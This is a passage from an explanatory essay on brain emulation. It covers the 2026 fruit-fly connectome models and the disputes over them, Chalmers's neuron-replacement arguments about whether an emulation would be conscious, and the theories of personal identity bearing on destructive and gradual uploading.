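# Brain emulations: consciousness, personal identity and moral status

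## What a brain emulation is, and what exists today

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, neuron by neuron or in finer detail, so that the model behaves as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes what building one would require. Neuroscientists want emulations in order to study how perception and memory arise from circuits, and clinicians would like to test treatments on them. Some people hope to survive death by being emulated. Philosophers have asked whether an emulation would have experiences, whether it would be the same person as the one whose brain was modeled, and what others would owe it.

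### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation*, a 2025 survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce the processes that produced them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

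A language model trained on someone's diary picks up the author's style and opinions and may imitate both convincingly. But the diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the author's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

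By this standard, some projects with ambitious names are simulations. The Transmitter reported in November (*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026) that Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. This kind of imaging cannot resolve single neurons, so the model will learn patterns in the brain's large-scale signals without copying the circuits that produce them.

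The words "at some chosen level" allow for models with very different amounts of detail. A model might copy which neurons fire and when but ignore the chemistry inside each cell, or it might include individual proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the right level as an unsettled empirical question. They also propose a baseline, the "minimal brain emulation", with criteria such as the accuracy of a model's wiring, the variety of its cell types and whether its connections can change with experience. A model that meets the baseline is only a candidate, and how faithfully it matches the animal is measured separately.

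### From a living brain to a running model

Emulating a brain takes three steps. Researchers first record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, using electrodes or fluorescent markers that light up when a neuron is active. They may also switch chosen neurons on or off to find out which others they affect, because recording alone shows only correlations. Researchers later judge the model by how well it matches these data.

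The second step is to make a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections (synapses) between them. This destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, remove the brain and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, because electron microscopes need slices that thin to show single synapses. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

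In the third step, programmers turn the map into equations, tune them to any available recordings, and run the model. Some also connect the model to a virtual body, since what an animal senses depends on how it has just moved.

Moving a mind from a brain to a computer in this way is called uploading. With present methods it would have to be destructive uploading, in which the scan destroys the brain. Philosophers also discuss two kinds that no existing technology allows: nondestructive uploading, which leaves the original brain intact, and gradual uploading, which replaces the brain part by part until no tissue remains. Whether the person moves too is a question about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two coins from the same die may be exactly alike without being numerically identical.

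A functional isomorph of a system is a second system whose parts play the same causal roles as the parts of the first, whatever those parts are made of. A faithful emulation would be a functional isomorph of the brain at the level of detail its builders chose. A system is conscious if it has experiences, that is, if there is something it is like to be that system. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it.

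The philosophical arguments start from a faithful emulation, but nobody has built one of a human or any other animal. As of December 2026, researchers have built only simplified or partial models of roundworms, larval zebrafish, fruit flies, mice and other animals. The dispute over the 2026 fruit-fly models has made it much clearer what a faithful emulation would require.

### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

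In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to groom dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes combining parts that others had mostly already published. The brain is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Its voltage rises and falls with its inputs, leaks back toward a resting value of −52 millivolts, and triggers a spike when it reaches −45 millivolts. Every neuron has the same settings. A connection's strength is its number of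 synapses times a single constant, positive if the sending neuron excites and negative if it inhibits.

The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints. The brain and body models run alternately in steps of 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, activity spreads through the brain model, and the program reads the activity of a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. The program turns their activity into instructions such as "forward", "left" or "groom" and sends these to controllers that had already learned to move the legs by imitating real flies. Eon Systems acknowledges that its staff chose the links between neurons and movements by hand, somewhat arbitrarily, and that the visual activity is "decorative" because it hardly affects the fly's behavior. Learning,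 hunger and hormones are largely missing.

The brain model selected among a few behaviours and steered, while the body's controllers produced the leg movements that made the video convincing. This is the main complaint in the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, and it is more telling because the foundation promotes brain emulation. The foundation argues that with such a competent body, the output of a random number generator could pass for a fly. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, similarly said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might have produced a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to tell. Shiu conceded to the same reporter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer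 "digital twin" or "embodied model". He is also a co-author of *State of Brain Emulation*, and by its definitions the Eon fly does not walk for the reasons a real fly does, because circuits in a real fly's nerve cord (the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord) coordinate its legs, and Eon's model has no nerve cord.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested how little a lifelike walk proves. They attached the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate artificial network learned by trial and error to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's six legs, with recordings of real walking flies as its target. The worm's wiring stayed fixed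 throughout.

The model walked like a fly, even in its joint angles and leg coordination. Yet a real fly has more motor neurons controlling its legs than the worm has neurons in total. Only the added network learned, and the worm's connectome just had to supply activity varied enough for that network to use. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can behave like an animal without resembling it inside, and that theirs is not an emulation because its components have lost their biological meaning.

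The reviewers of *The digital sphinx*, whose reports *eLife* published with the paper, accepted its central point but found gaps in the evidence. *The digital sphinx* asserts that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, but it does not report that comparison. Worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits, and one reviewer suspected that navigation by sight would be harder to fake than walking. These objections limit how far the result generalises, but a single counterexample is still enough to show that lifelike behaviour does not prove a model is an emulation.

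### What a wiring map leaves out

The Eon model lacked a nerve cord because its map covered only the brain. Newer maps cover both the brain and the nerve cord. A female fly's connectome appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, as Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reported, and a consortium published a male fly's in *Cell* on 3 September. The male map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work, reports that it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

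Such a map records which neurons connect and at how many points. It omits how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take, and the electrical properties of each neuron. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) lists these gaps in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a reply to the hobbyists who had used the male map to play video games, and concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". The map also omits most gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, and the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond when an animal is hungry or alarmed.

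In a study from the autumn, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the complete female map in the simulated NeuroMechFly body without training any part of it. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas. When they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18%. This looks like good evidence that the fly's ability to navigate comes from the specific pattern of wiring.

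This evidence is weaker than it looks. In late November Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the set-up and traced the navigation to a hand-written rule that slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger. The network contributes one number to that rule, a measure of how attractive the odour is. With the rule switched off, the fly found 1.9 of 32 sources, no better than a random walk. With the number fixed at +1, the fly found 23.5 sources with the intact network, 22.9 with a shuffled one, and 24.8 with one that lacked its centre for learning about odours. The rebuild was not exact, since its intact fly scored 22.8 where the original had scored about 30. But Minnick and colleagues had seen the same effect on a smaller scale, when fixing the number restored most of the lost navigation in their damaged networks. They say they have not shown that the connectome computes the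 turn.

Their model found the food, but its neural activity was also unlike a fly's. In a fly, any one smell activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent odours. In the model it activated 68%, and many kept firing with no odour present.

Muñoz Arias also tested both maps without such help. Sugar on the mouthparts made the model extend its proboscis, and a leg resisted when pushed. The circuits of single legs produced a rhythm only when he replaced the spiking neurons with a simpler model of average firing rates. The six legs never coordinated, and the simulated fly could not hold itself upright or stabilise itself in the air. He offers three possible reasons: synapse counts may be a poor guide to synapse strength; the model lacks neuromodulation, plasticity and most gap junctions; and the virtual body may differ from the real one.

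### What would validate an emulation

If behaviour is a poor test, an alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. The Carboncopies Foundation judges a model by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as the living animal's, including when the animal is at rest. In a fly model, for example, it would look for a working internal compass and the memories of an individual fly. It adds that the field has no agreed list of criteria. Zanichelli and colleagues want models to predict neural activity that their builders withheld from them, to respond as the animal does when an experimenter disturbs chosen neurons, and to behave properly in a body.

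Researchers can already shuffle the wiring and see whether the result survives, as both autumn studies did. In the navigation case, shuffling destroyed the performance, but only because it changed the one number that the hand-written rule needed. Muñoz Arias concludes that such a test is only as specific as the interface between network and body. An *eLife* reviewer raised a harder problem, asking whether Brunton's team, who knew beforehand that their model was nonsense, could have discovered this from the finished model if they had not known.

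Comparing an emulation with the living brain might answer that, but the recordings are not good enough yet. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. The best recordings covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm, mostly too slowly to catch single spikes. Even a perfect emulation of a worm could therefore not yet be checked against a complete recording. Recordings and a wiring map from the same individual are rarer still, though Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary set for one zebrafish larva.

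The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. According to the 2025 survey, the largest piece mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues think mapping a mammal's brain is hard but possible in principle, since fixed tissue doesn't have to be imaged right away. They are much less hopeful about recording the activity of every neuron in a living brain. Anyone who emulates a person will probably have to infer much of how that person's neurons behaved from the brain's structure, and no one yet knows how to do that reliably, even for a fly.

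## Would an emulation be conscious?

No instrument detects consciousness, and nobody knows how a brain produces it. Philosophers have therefore asked the narrower question of whether a system with the same causal organization as a conscious brain would also be conscious. Functionalists answer yes, because they think causal organization determines whether a system has a mind, whatever it is made of. On the biological view, consciousness depends on properties of living tissue that a computer lacks. David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for the functionalist answer in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He applied it to uploading in a 2010 article, part of which reappeared as *Mind Uploading* (2014).

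### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Imagine that surgeons replace one neuron in a conscious person's brain with a silicon chip. The chip responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have done, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. The surgeons replace a second neuron, then a third, until none are left. At every stage the person behaves just as they would have without the surgery, and still claims to be conscious. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

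1. Surgeons could in principle replace all of a conscious person's neurons with parts that play the same causal roles, so that the person's behaviour never changed.
2. During the replacement, consciousness would vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.
3. It would not vanish suddenly.
4. It would not fade.
5. So the person would still be conscious when no neurons were left.
6. If a brain of chips would be conscious, so would software with the same causal organization.
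7. So a faithful emulation of a conscious brain would be conscious.

Chalmers rejects sudden loss of consciousness because it would make a person's whole experience depend on one tiny part. Surgeons could switch the experience off and on by swapping a single neuron for its chip and back. If that neuron seems special, they could replace it in ten smaller pieces. Experience would then either fade across the pieces or vanish with one of them, perhaps only a few molecules. No known fundamental law contains a jump like that, and any point chosen for it would be arbitrary.

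Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, a patient halfway through the replacement, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise. If consciousness fades, he is experiencing only a tepid pink and a distant rumble. He would then be conscious and reason as well as anyone, yet be wrong about almost everything he experiences and unable to find out. People's experiences also fade as they fall asleep, but their abilities fade too, whereas Joe can still tell apart shades of red that, by hypothesis, look the same to him. Chalmers grants that this involves no contradiction but thinks it very unlikely, because conscious beings who reason well can generally judge their own experiences correctly.

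John Searle, a critic of functionalism, imagined the patient's experience differently. The patient knows that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that a new belief such as "I can't see" would have to show up in some process in the brain, and every process is the same as before. This seems right unless beliefs can change when nothing in the brain does, so anyone who thinks consciousness would fade has to accept that Joe notices nothing.

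### Organizational invariance

Chalmers concludes from this that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kind of experiences, a principle he calls organizational invariance. A description of a functional organization lists the system's components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states and the inputs determine the next states and the outputs. The components can be anything that follows the rules. The description must be detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain probably means describing it at the level of neurons.

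The fading qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience) would show at most that the isomorph has some experience. The isomorph might still see blue where the original saw red. Chalmers addresses this possibility with his "dancing qualia" argument, which he repeated in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. He imagines replacing the brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable steps cannot lead from red to blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. A surgeon then installs the silicon version of that tenth beside the original tissue, with a switch between them. As the surgeon flips the switch, an apple changes from red to blue and back before the patient's eyes, but the patient, though paying full attention, notices nothing. Chalmers first thought this even harder to accept than fading qualia. Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia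 Argument* that Chalmers has since come to regard the fading qualia argument as the stronger one.

The principle explains why Chalmers is not troubled by the remark that a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, so a simulation leaves it out. But a simulated computer is a real computer, and gets real sums right, because being a computer depends only on organization. If consciousness also depends only on organization, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain will be conscious. The comparison shows that simulating something sometimes produces the real thing, but not whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing. Chalmers relies on the replacement argument for that.

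### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

The first premise rests on the idea that the brain is a machine. In *The Singularity* (2010) Chalmers reasons that every organ appears to consist of parts that obey physical laws, and that a computer can simulate such parts as closely as anyone likes. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. Artificial minds would then still be possible, but not brain emulations, which are software. If Penrose were right, organizational invariance might still be true, but no program would be an isomorph of a brain. Chalmers sees little evidence that the behavior of neurons is uncomputable.

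A more pressing problem is how much detail an isomorph needs. Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a connectome would not be enough. It leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can turn a neuron that fires steadily into one that fires in bursts. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering the wiring. Mandelbaum concludes that one must either adopt the biological view or become a "subneural functionalist", who thinks the relevant organization lies below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. If it lies at the level of molecules, he thinks emulation is out of reach for the foreseeable future.

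A functionalist can accept the second option, since Chalmers's isomorph already includes components smaller than neurons wherever they matter. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield raised a similar worry, that neurons constantly adapt. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that simulating the chemistry behind this adaptation adds a great deal of work but no new kind of obstacle. Mandelbaum's evidence gives strong reason to doubt that a wiring map would allow quick and easy emulation. It doesn't show that an emulation could not be conscious in principle, and he does not claim that the biological view is true.

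The level of detail also determines which models the argument covers. Chalmers's case against fading depends on Joe functioning exactly as before. If a crude model replaced part of Joe's brain, his abilities would change, and his experience could dim along with them, as it does when he gets sleepy. The fruit-fly models of 2026 differ too much from fly brains for the argument to show that they have experiences, even if real flies do. Chalmers does allow for small errors. He thinks an upload need only match the brain to within roughly the level of the brain's background noise, since its own activity fluctuates that much.

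### What the patient's report is worth

Suppose that surgeons carried out the replacement and the patient reported that nothing had changed. The chips guarantee this report whether experience stayed or faded. Its probability is 1 on either hypothesis, so hearing it should not change the odds between them. Chalmers concedes that there is no point in doing the experiment because everyone knows what the patient would say. He adds that the result would be hard to dispute seriously, which does not fit well with the concession. The report would test only whether the chips worked, since a patient who reported a change would show that they were not true duplicates.

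He more plausibly predicts that people would stop doubting once their friends and relatives had chips in their heads and behaved normally. But people would stop doubting whether or not those friends and relatives were conscious.

Chalmers's case therefore depends on the general claim that a rational being who is paying attention will notice a large change in its own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that this holds here and finds it not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in such a case. Dietrich (1998) argues that the gap in the dancing-qualia argument cannot be closed. Some real patients are also blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. The philosopher Ned Block, whose objection Mogensen reports, answers that Joe is impaired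 too, in his ability to tell what he is experiencing. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organization is normal assumes that functional organization is all that matters.

Block's objection seems correct as far as it goes. All the evidence that people can track their own experience comes from people with ordinary brains, in whom experience and function have always changed together. Nobody has seen a case in which only the material changed. Chalmers's best reply is that our brains constantly replace their molecules, so if a change of material could alter experience without our noticing, the colours we experience might be changing now. This reply is effective against the view that any physical difference might matter, but less so against the view that only the change from living cells to silicon matters, because the brain replaces its molecules with others of the same kind.

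### Between fading and sudden loss

Mogensen disputes the second premise, that consciousness must vanish, fade or stay. If a vivid experience of a basketball game is a particular pattern of activity spread across the brain, then the pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less clear that it is still *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, though it never holds a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it would become indeterminate whether Joe was having the full, vivid experience, but he would definitely not be having a dimmer one. No single replacement would end his experience, and he would never be wrong about an experience he was definitely having.

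This lets the biological view avoid the objection, but only if there can be borderline cases of consciousness, in which there is no fact about whether a being has any experience at all. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find that very hard to believe. Mogensen points out that a sharp first moment of consciousness is also hard to believe, since evolution led from single cells to humans in tiny steps. His answer also requires experience to be holistic. If surgeons replaced only the neurons for vision, we would expect the patient to hear but not see, and not to notice the loss, which brings back the problem of Joe. Mogensen has to deny that the remaining brain activity could support hearing on its own, outside a pattern that counts as brain activity as a whole.

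He also defends sudden loss. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the page is blank. The writing fades, but for as long as there is a sentence, it describes the socks as bright yellow. Experience might likewise keep its full content until the activity that carries it gives out. Mogensen does not show that either account is true, but he does show that someone who rejects organizational invariance need not accept a case like Joe's, which makes Chalmers's argument considerably weaker than it first appears.

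### From chips to software

A brain made of chips has a physical part for each neuron and a physical link for each connection. An ordinary computer running an emulation instead stores each neuron's state as numbers in memory, which its processors read, update and write back. Someone might therefore agree that the chips preserve consciousness and still doubt that the program does.

Chalmers extends the series to cover this by imagining that a tiny person replaces each neuron and does its job. The tiny people then take over one another's neurons, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work by reading and changing marks on paper, roughly as a processor does with memory. Chalmers accepts that the whole system would have experiences, though the person inside it would not share them. Block and Searle consider such results absurd. Block's example is the population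 of China organized like a brain, and Searle's is a system of water pipes. Chalmers answers that a hundred billion neurons do produce experience, which is just as surprising.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, implies the opposite about ordinary computers. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, explain that it starts with features they take every experience to have, such as being a unified whole with definite limits, and looks for matching features in physical systems. One first measures how far the present state of a set of physical units determines the set's own causes and effects. One then divides the set where the division makes the least difference, and measures how much of this causal power is lost. This loss is the set's integrated information, φ<sub>s</sub>.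 Among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest value counts as a conscious whole. The calculation depends on the machine's physical units and how they affect one another, so under the theory, performing the right function does not by itself make a machine conscious.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to pairs of small systems built from units that are either on or off. In each pair, a basic computer that stores its instructions in memory completely simulates the other system. The two are functionally equivalent, but according to the theory they do not have equivalent experiences. This result does not depend on what the simulated system is doing. Findlay and colleagues infer that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons,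 without reproducing the person's experience.

The case shows what the theory implies, but not that the theory is true, because a functionalist can accept the calculation and still deny that φ<sub>s</sub> measures consciousness. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses gradual replacement to argue against the theory's implication that simulated brains would not be conscious. If engineers moved a chip brain's work onto an ordinary computer bit by bit, the theory implies that the experience would be lost somewhere along the way, while the person went on reporting it. Supporters of the theory can at least explain a sudden loss. Only the set with the highest φ<sub>s</sub> is conscious, and a small change in the hardware could change which set that is. They still have to accept that the person would never notice.

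Marshall and colleagues stress that the theory applies to any material, so it is not a version of the biological view. It does not rule out a conscious machine whose physical circuits are connected as the brain's neurons are. If Marshall and colleagues are right, two emulations of the same person could behave identically on different hardware, yet only one might be conscious.

### Does it have to be alive?

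One argument for the biological view starts from a memory experiment that Mandelbaum describes. People briefly see three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total, but if a cue after the letters disappear tells them which row to report, they can name three or four from any row. Block infers that they experienced all twelve letters, and therefore that people experience more than they can report. This is a problem for theories on which a state is conscious because it is available for report. It is a much weaker objection to organizational invariance, because an isomorph would also copy the processes behind the unreported letters.

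Massimo Pigliucci, in a 2014 reply to Chalmers, compares consciousness with photosynthesis, arguing that a computer can model all the chemistry of a leaf and still produce no sugar. This is the same point as the simulated rainstorm, and Chalmers can agree about the leaf, but the two cases differ. If someone replaced a plant's leaves with parts that made no sugar, the plant would starve, so the parts would not be functional duplicates. If consciousness disappeared during neuron replacement, nothing else would go wrong. The biological theorist therefore has to hold that consciousness is a product whose absence makes no difference to what the person does.

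In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that experience is rooted in the brain's regulation of a body that has to keep itself alive, and that what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is made of. A program has no metabolism to maintain, which is a real difference between brains and computers. But Chalmers claimed that nobody knows of a difference in principle which suggests that only biological systems can be conscious, so Seth still has to show that metabolism matters for experience. Chalmers's patient keeps a living body throughout, so a view like Seth's might allow that a person with a silicon brain is conscious but deny that a bodiless emulation is. Chalmers could then ask what would happen if surgeons also replaced the body's organs one by one.

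Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further and treat self-maintaining life as necessary for consciousness, as part of a metaphysics in which experience, not matter, is fundamental. They define consciousness as the kind of experience that consists in a living thing maintaining itself. If a machine had experiences of some other kind, they write, we would need another word for them. But defining consciousness this way doesn't settle the original question of whether there would be something it is like to be the emulation.

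### What the argument establishes

If all the premises hold, a faithful emulation is as conscious as the brain it copies, but the argument does not explain why either is conscious. Daniel Dennett, who liked the argument, wondered why it had not persuaded Chalmers that consciousness is nothing over and above physical processes. Chalmers replied in 2012 that it only puts brains and their isomorphs on a par, so any mystery about one applies to the other. He also agreed that someone who holds the biological view can consistently deny that a perfect simulation is conscious, because a simulated brain is made of silicon and is not a physical duplicate of the original.

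Global workspace theory and higher-order thought theory, two of the leading scientific theories, are compatible with every premise. The first holds that a state is conscious when many other mental processes can use it, and the second that a state is conscious when the system has a thought about it. Penrose has to reject the first premise when the replacement parts are programs. Biological theorists can either follow Mogensen and deny that consciousness must vanish, fade or stay, or accept that it fades and that Joe is mistaken. Supporters of integrated information theory can accept that a brain made of chips would be conscious but reject the step from chips to software. So can those who, like Seth, tie experience to a living body. The argument applies to emulations running on ordinary computers only if that step holds.

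## Would the emulation be the same person?

An emulation could be conscious, and have all of someone's memories and opinions, without being that person. Chalmers shows this by imagining a twin whose brain and body match his own molecule for molecule, so that the two have the same kind of conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still die, though the twin's survival might be some consolation to him. The two men are exactly alike but not numerically identical. So even if organizational invariance is true, we can infer from it only what kind of experiences an emulation has, not who it is.

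An emulation of Chalmers would have his memories because he lived through the events and a scanner recorded the traces they left in his brain, whereas the twin's memories merely happen to match his. This difference may matter, because the twin case shows that likeness alone is not enough for survival, but likeness with the right history might be enough.

Chalmers calls people optimists if they think the upload would be the original person, and pessimists if they think it would not. For a pessimist, destructive uploading kills someone and replaces them with a digital twin. Philosophers had already argued about the same question with the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a body and builds a perfect duplicate out of new matter. Derek Parfit discussed it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Chalmers largely extends Parfit's discussion to uploading.

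### Two arguments about Dave

Yesterday, technicians scanned Dave's brain without harming it and started an emulation, DigiDave. The man with the original brain, BioDave, goes home to Dave's house and Dave's friends. Nearly everyone would say that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. The pessimistic argument starts from there:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original brain survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
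3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because the technicians make DigiDave in the same way in both cases. It would be odd if he became Dave only because something happened to a body in another room.

In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job, until they have replaced all of it after 100 months. Dave<sub>n</sub> is the person after n months, so Dave<sub>0</sub> is Dave before the surgery.

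1. For every n below 100, Dave<sub>n+1</sub> is the same person as Dave<sub>n</sub>.
2. If so, Dave<sub>100</sub> is Dave, and Dave survives gradual uploading.
3. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading, in which machines replace his whole brain at once.
4. So Dave survives instant destructive uploading.

If losing 1% of his brain might kill Dave, the steps can be made smaller, down to single neurons. People lose neurons all the time and, as far as anyone can tell, survive. The second premise is the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. To support the third, Chalmers imagines speeding up the surgery from years to hours, then to minutes and seconds. No speed stands out as the one at which Dave would no longer survive.

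The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise is false.

### Which premise to give up

Most theories of personal identity require some continuity over time, but they disagree about what has to continue. Biological theories require a living brain or organism to continue, while psychological theories require a mental life in which earlier memories and intentions cause later ones. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes two versions of the psychological theory. The wide version accepts any causal route from the earlier mental states to the later ones, including a scan. The narrow version, which he thinks is arguably the standard view, requires the same brain to carry them throughout. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough. Hardly anyone thinks that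 a person has to keep exactly the same matter, or that having the same kind of conscious states is enough to make someone the same person.

| Theory | Nondestructive: is DigiDave Dave? | Gradual: does Dave survive? | Instant and destructive: does Dave survive? | What its supporters reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | No | Not if he needs living brain tissue; yes if the rest of his body is enough | No | That every 1% step preserves Dave, or that speed makes no difference |
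| Narrow psychological | No | Yes, if the silicon brain counts as the same brain | No | That speed makes no difference |
| Wide psychological | He and BioDave have equal claims | Yes | Yes | One of the two pessimistic premises |
| Closest continuer | No, BioDave is closer | Yes | Yes | That destroying the brain makes no difference |
| Parfit's | No, but Dave has what matters in survival | Yes, or as good as yes | Yes, or as good as yes | That survival requires identity |

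The closest-continuer theory gives the answers that many people want, but it makes a person's survival depend on facts outside that person. Suppose a scanner that is meant to destroy Dave's brain jams and leaves it intact, and DigiDave, the emulation, wakes up in another city. On this theory, whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether the scanner jammed, although nothing about DigiDave would be different if it had worked. Chalmers notes that some will find this unacceptable.

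An optimist could instead insist that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave. If both are Dave, they are one and the same person, even though by now they may be thinking and feeling quite different things.

Parfit's view avoids this problem. In a thought experiment that philosophers call fission, surgeons separate the two halves of a man's brain and put them in different bodies, where each half works well and keeps much of his character. The man cannot be identical to both of the resulting people, and there is no reason to pick one. Yet it seems wrong to say that he has died, because either half alone would have counted as his survival. Parfit concludes that what matters is a psychological relation rather than identity, and that this relation can hold between one person and two successors. Dave could then survive as both BioDave and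 DigiDave without being identical to both.

Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply. It leaves open the awkward question of whether DigiDave has as good a claim to Dave's house as BioDave. Accepting it also means giving up something people care about a great deal, since most of us want to be there tomorrow ourselves, not just to have a suitable successor.

### Heaps and ships

The optimistic argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. A critic can say that survival also comes in degrees, so Dave might survive almost completely from each month to the next but hardly at all over the 100 months. Alternatively, a critic can say that at some stages there is no fact about whether Dave is still there.

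This objection shows that the argument is not a proof, but gives no reason to think that Dave dies. Everyone agrees in advance that the two ends of the heap series differ, whereas people dispute whether the person at the end of Dave's series is still Dave. Chalmers adds that if slow replacement kills gradually, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains may be killing us too. A biological theorist can answer, as with consciousness, that ordinary turnover replaces matter with more of the same kind.

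Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is to accept that Dave survives the gradual process but deny that he would therefore survive an instant one. On this view, a person needs the intermediate stages to survive the move from one system to another. Most people judge the ship of Theseus in a similar way. If its owners replace the planks one at a time over many years, most would call the result the same ship, but they would call a replica built from scratch a new ship. Chalmers doubts that the comparison proves much, because whether to call it the same ship seems partly a matter of words, unlike whether one is about to die.

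The intermediate stages of gradual uploading might matter because they keep consciousness continuous. If Dave stays awake while surgeons replace his neurons one at a time, he has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end. Chalmers takes this as extremely strong grounds for saying that Dave survives. But survival can't require an unbroken stream, since people survive dreamless sleep. The philosopher Barry Dainton therefore counts states on either side of a gap as continuous if they would have belonged to one stream had the person been conscious in between. On his view, people survive gradual uploading but not destructive scanning. Chalmers replied in 2012 that this may not show that a person survives the gap, because one can consistently suppose that an uninterrupted stream has one subject and an interrupted stream has two.

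Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and sure that it is the safest kind. In the 2012 reply he also considers whether survival might be a further fact, something basic beyond the physical and psychological connections. He is somewhat more drawn to the view that there are no deep facts about survival at all. In that case, he suspects, we have no special reason to care about our own futures rather than anyone else's, though he finds it impossible to stop caring. If that view is right, uploading might be no worse than a night's sleep, because sleep doesn't preserve us in the deep way we imagine either.

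### Does going slowly help?

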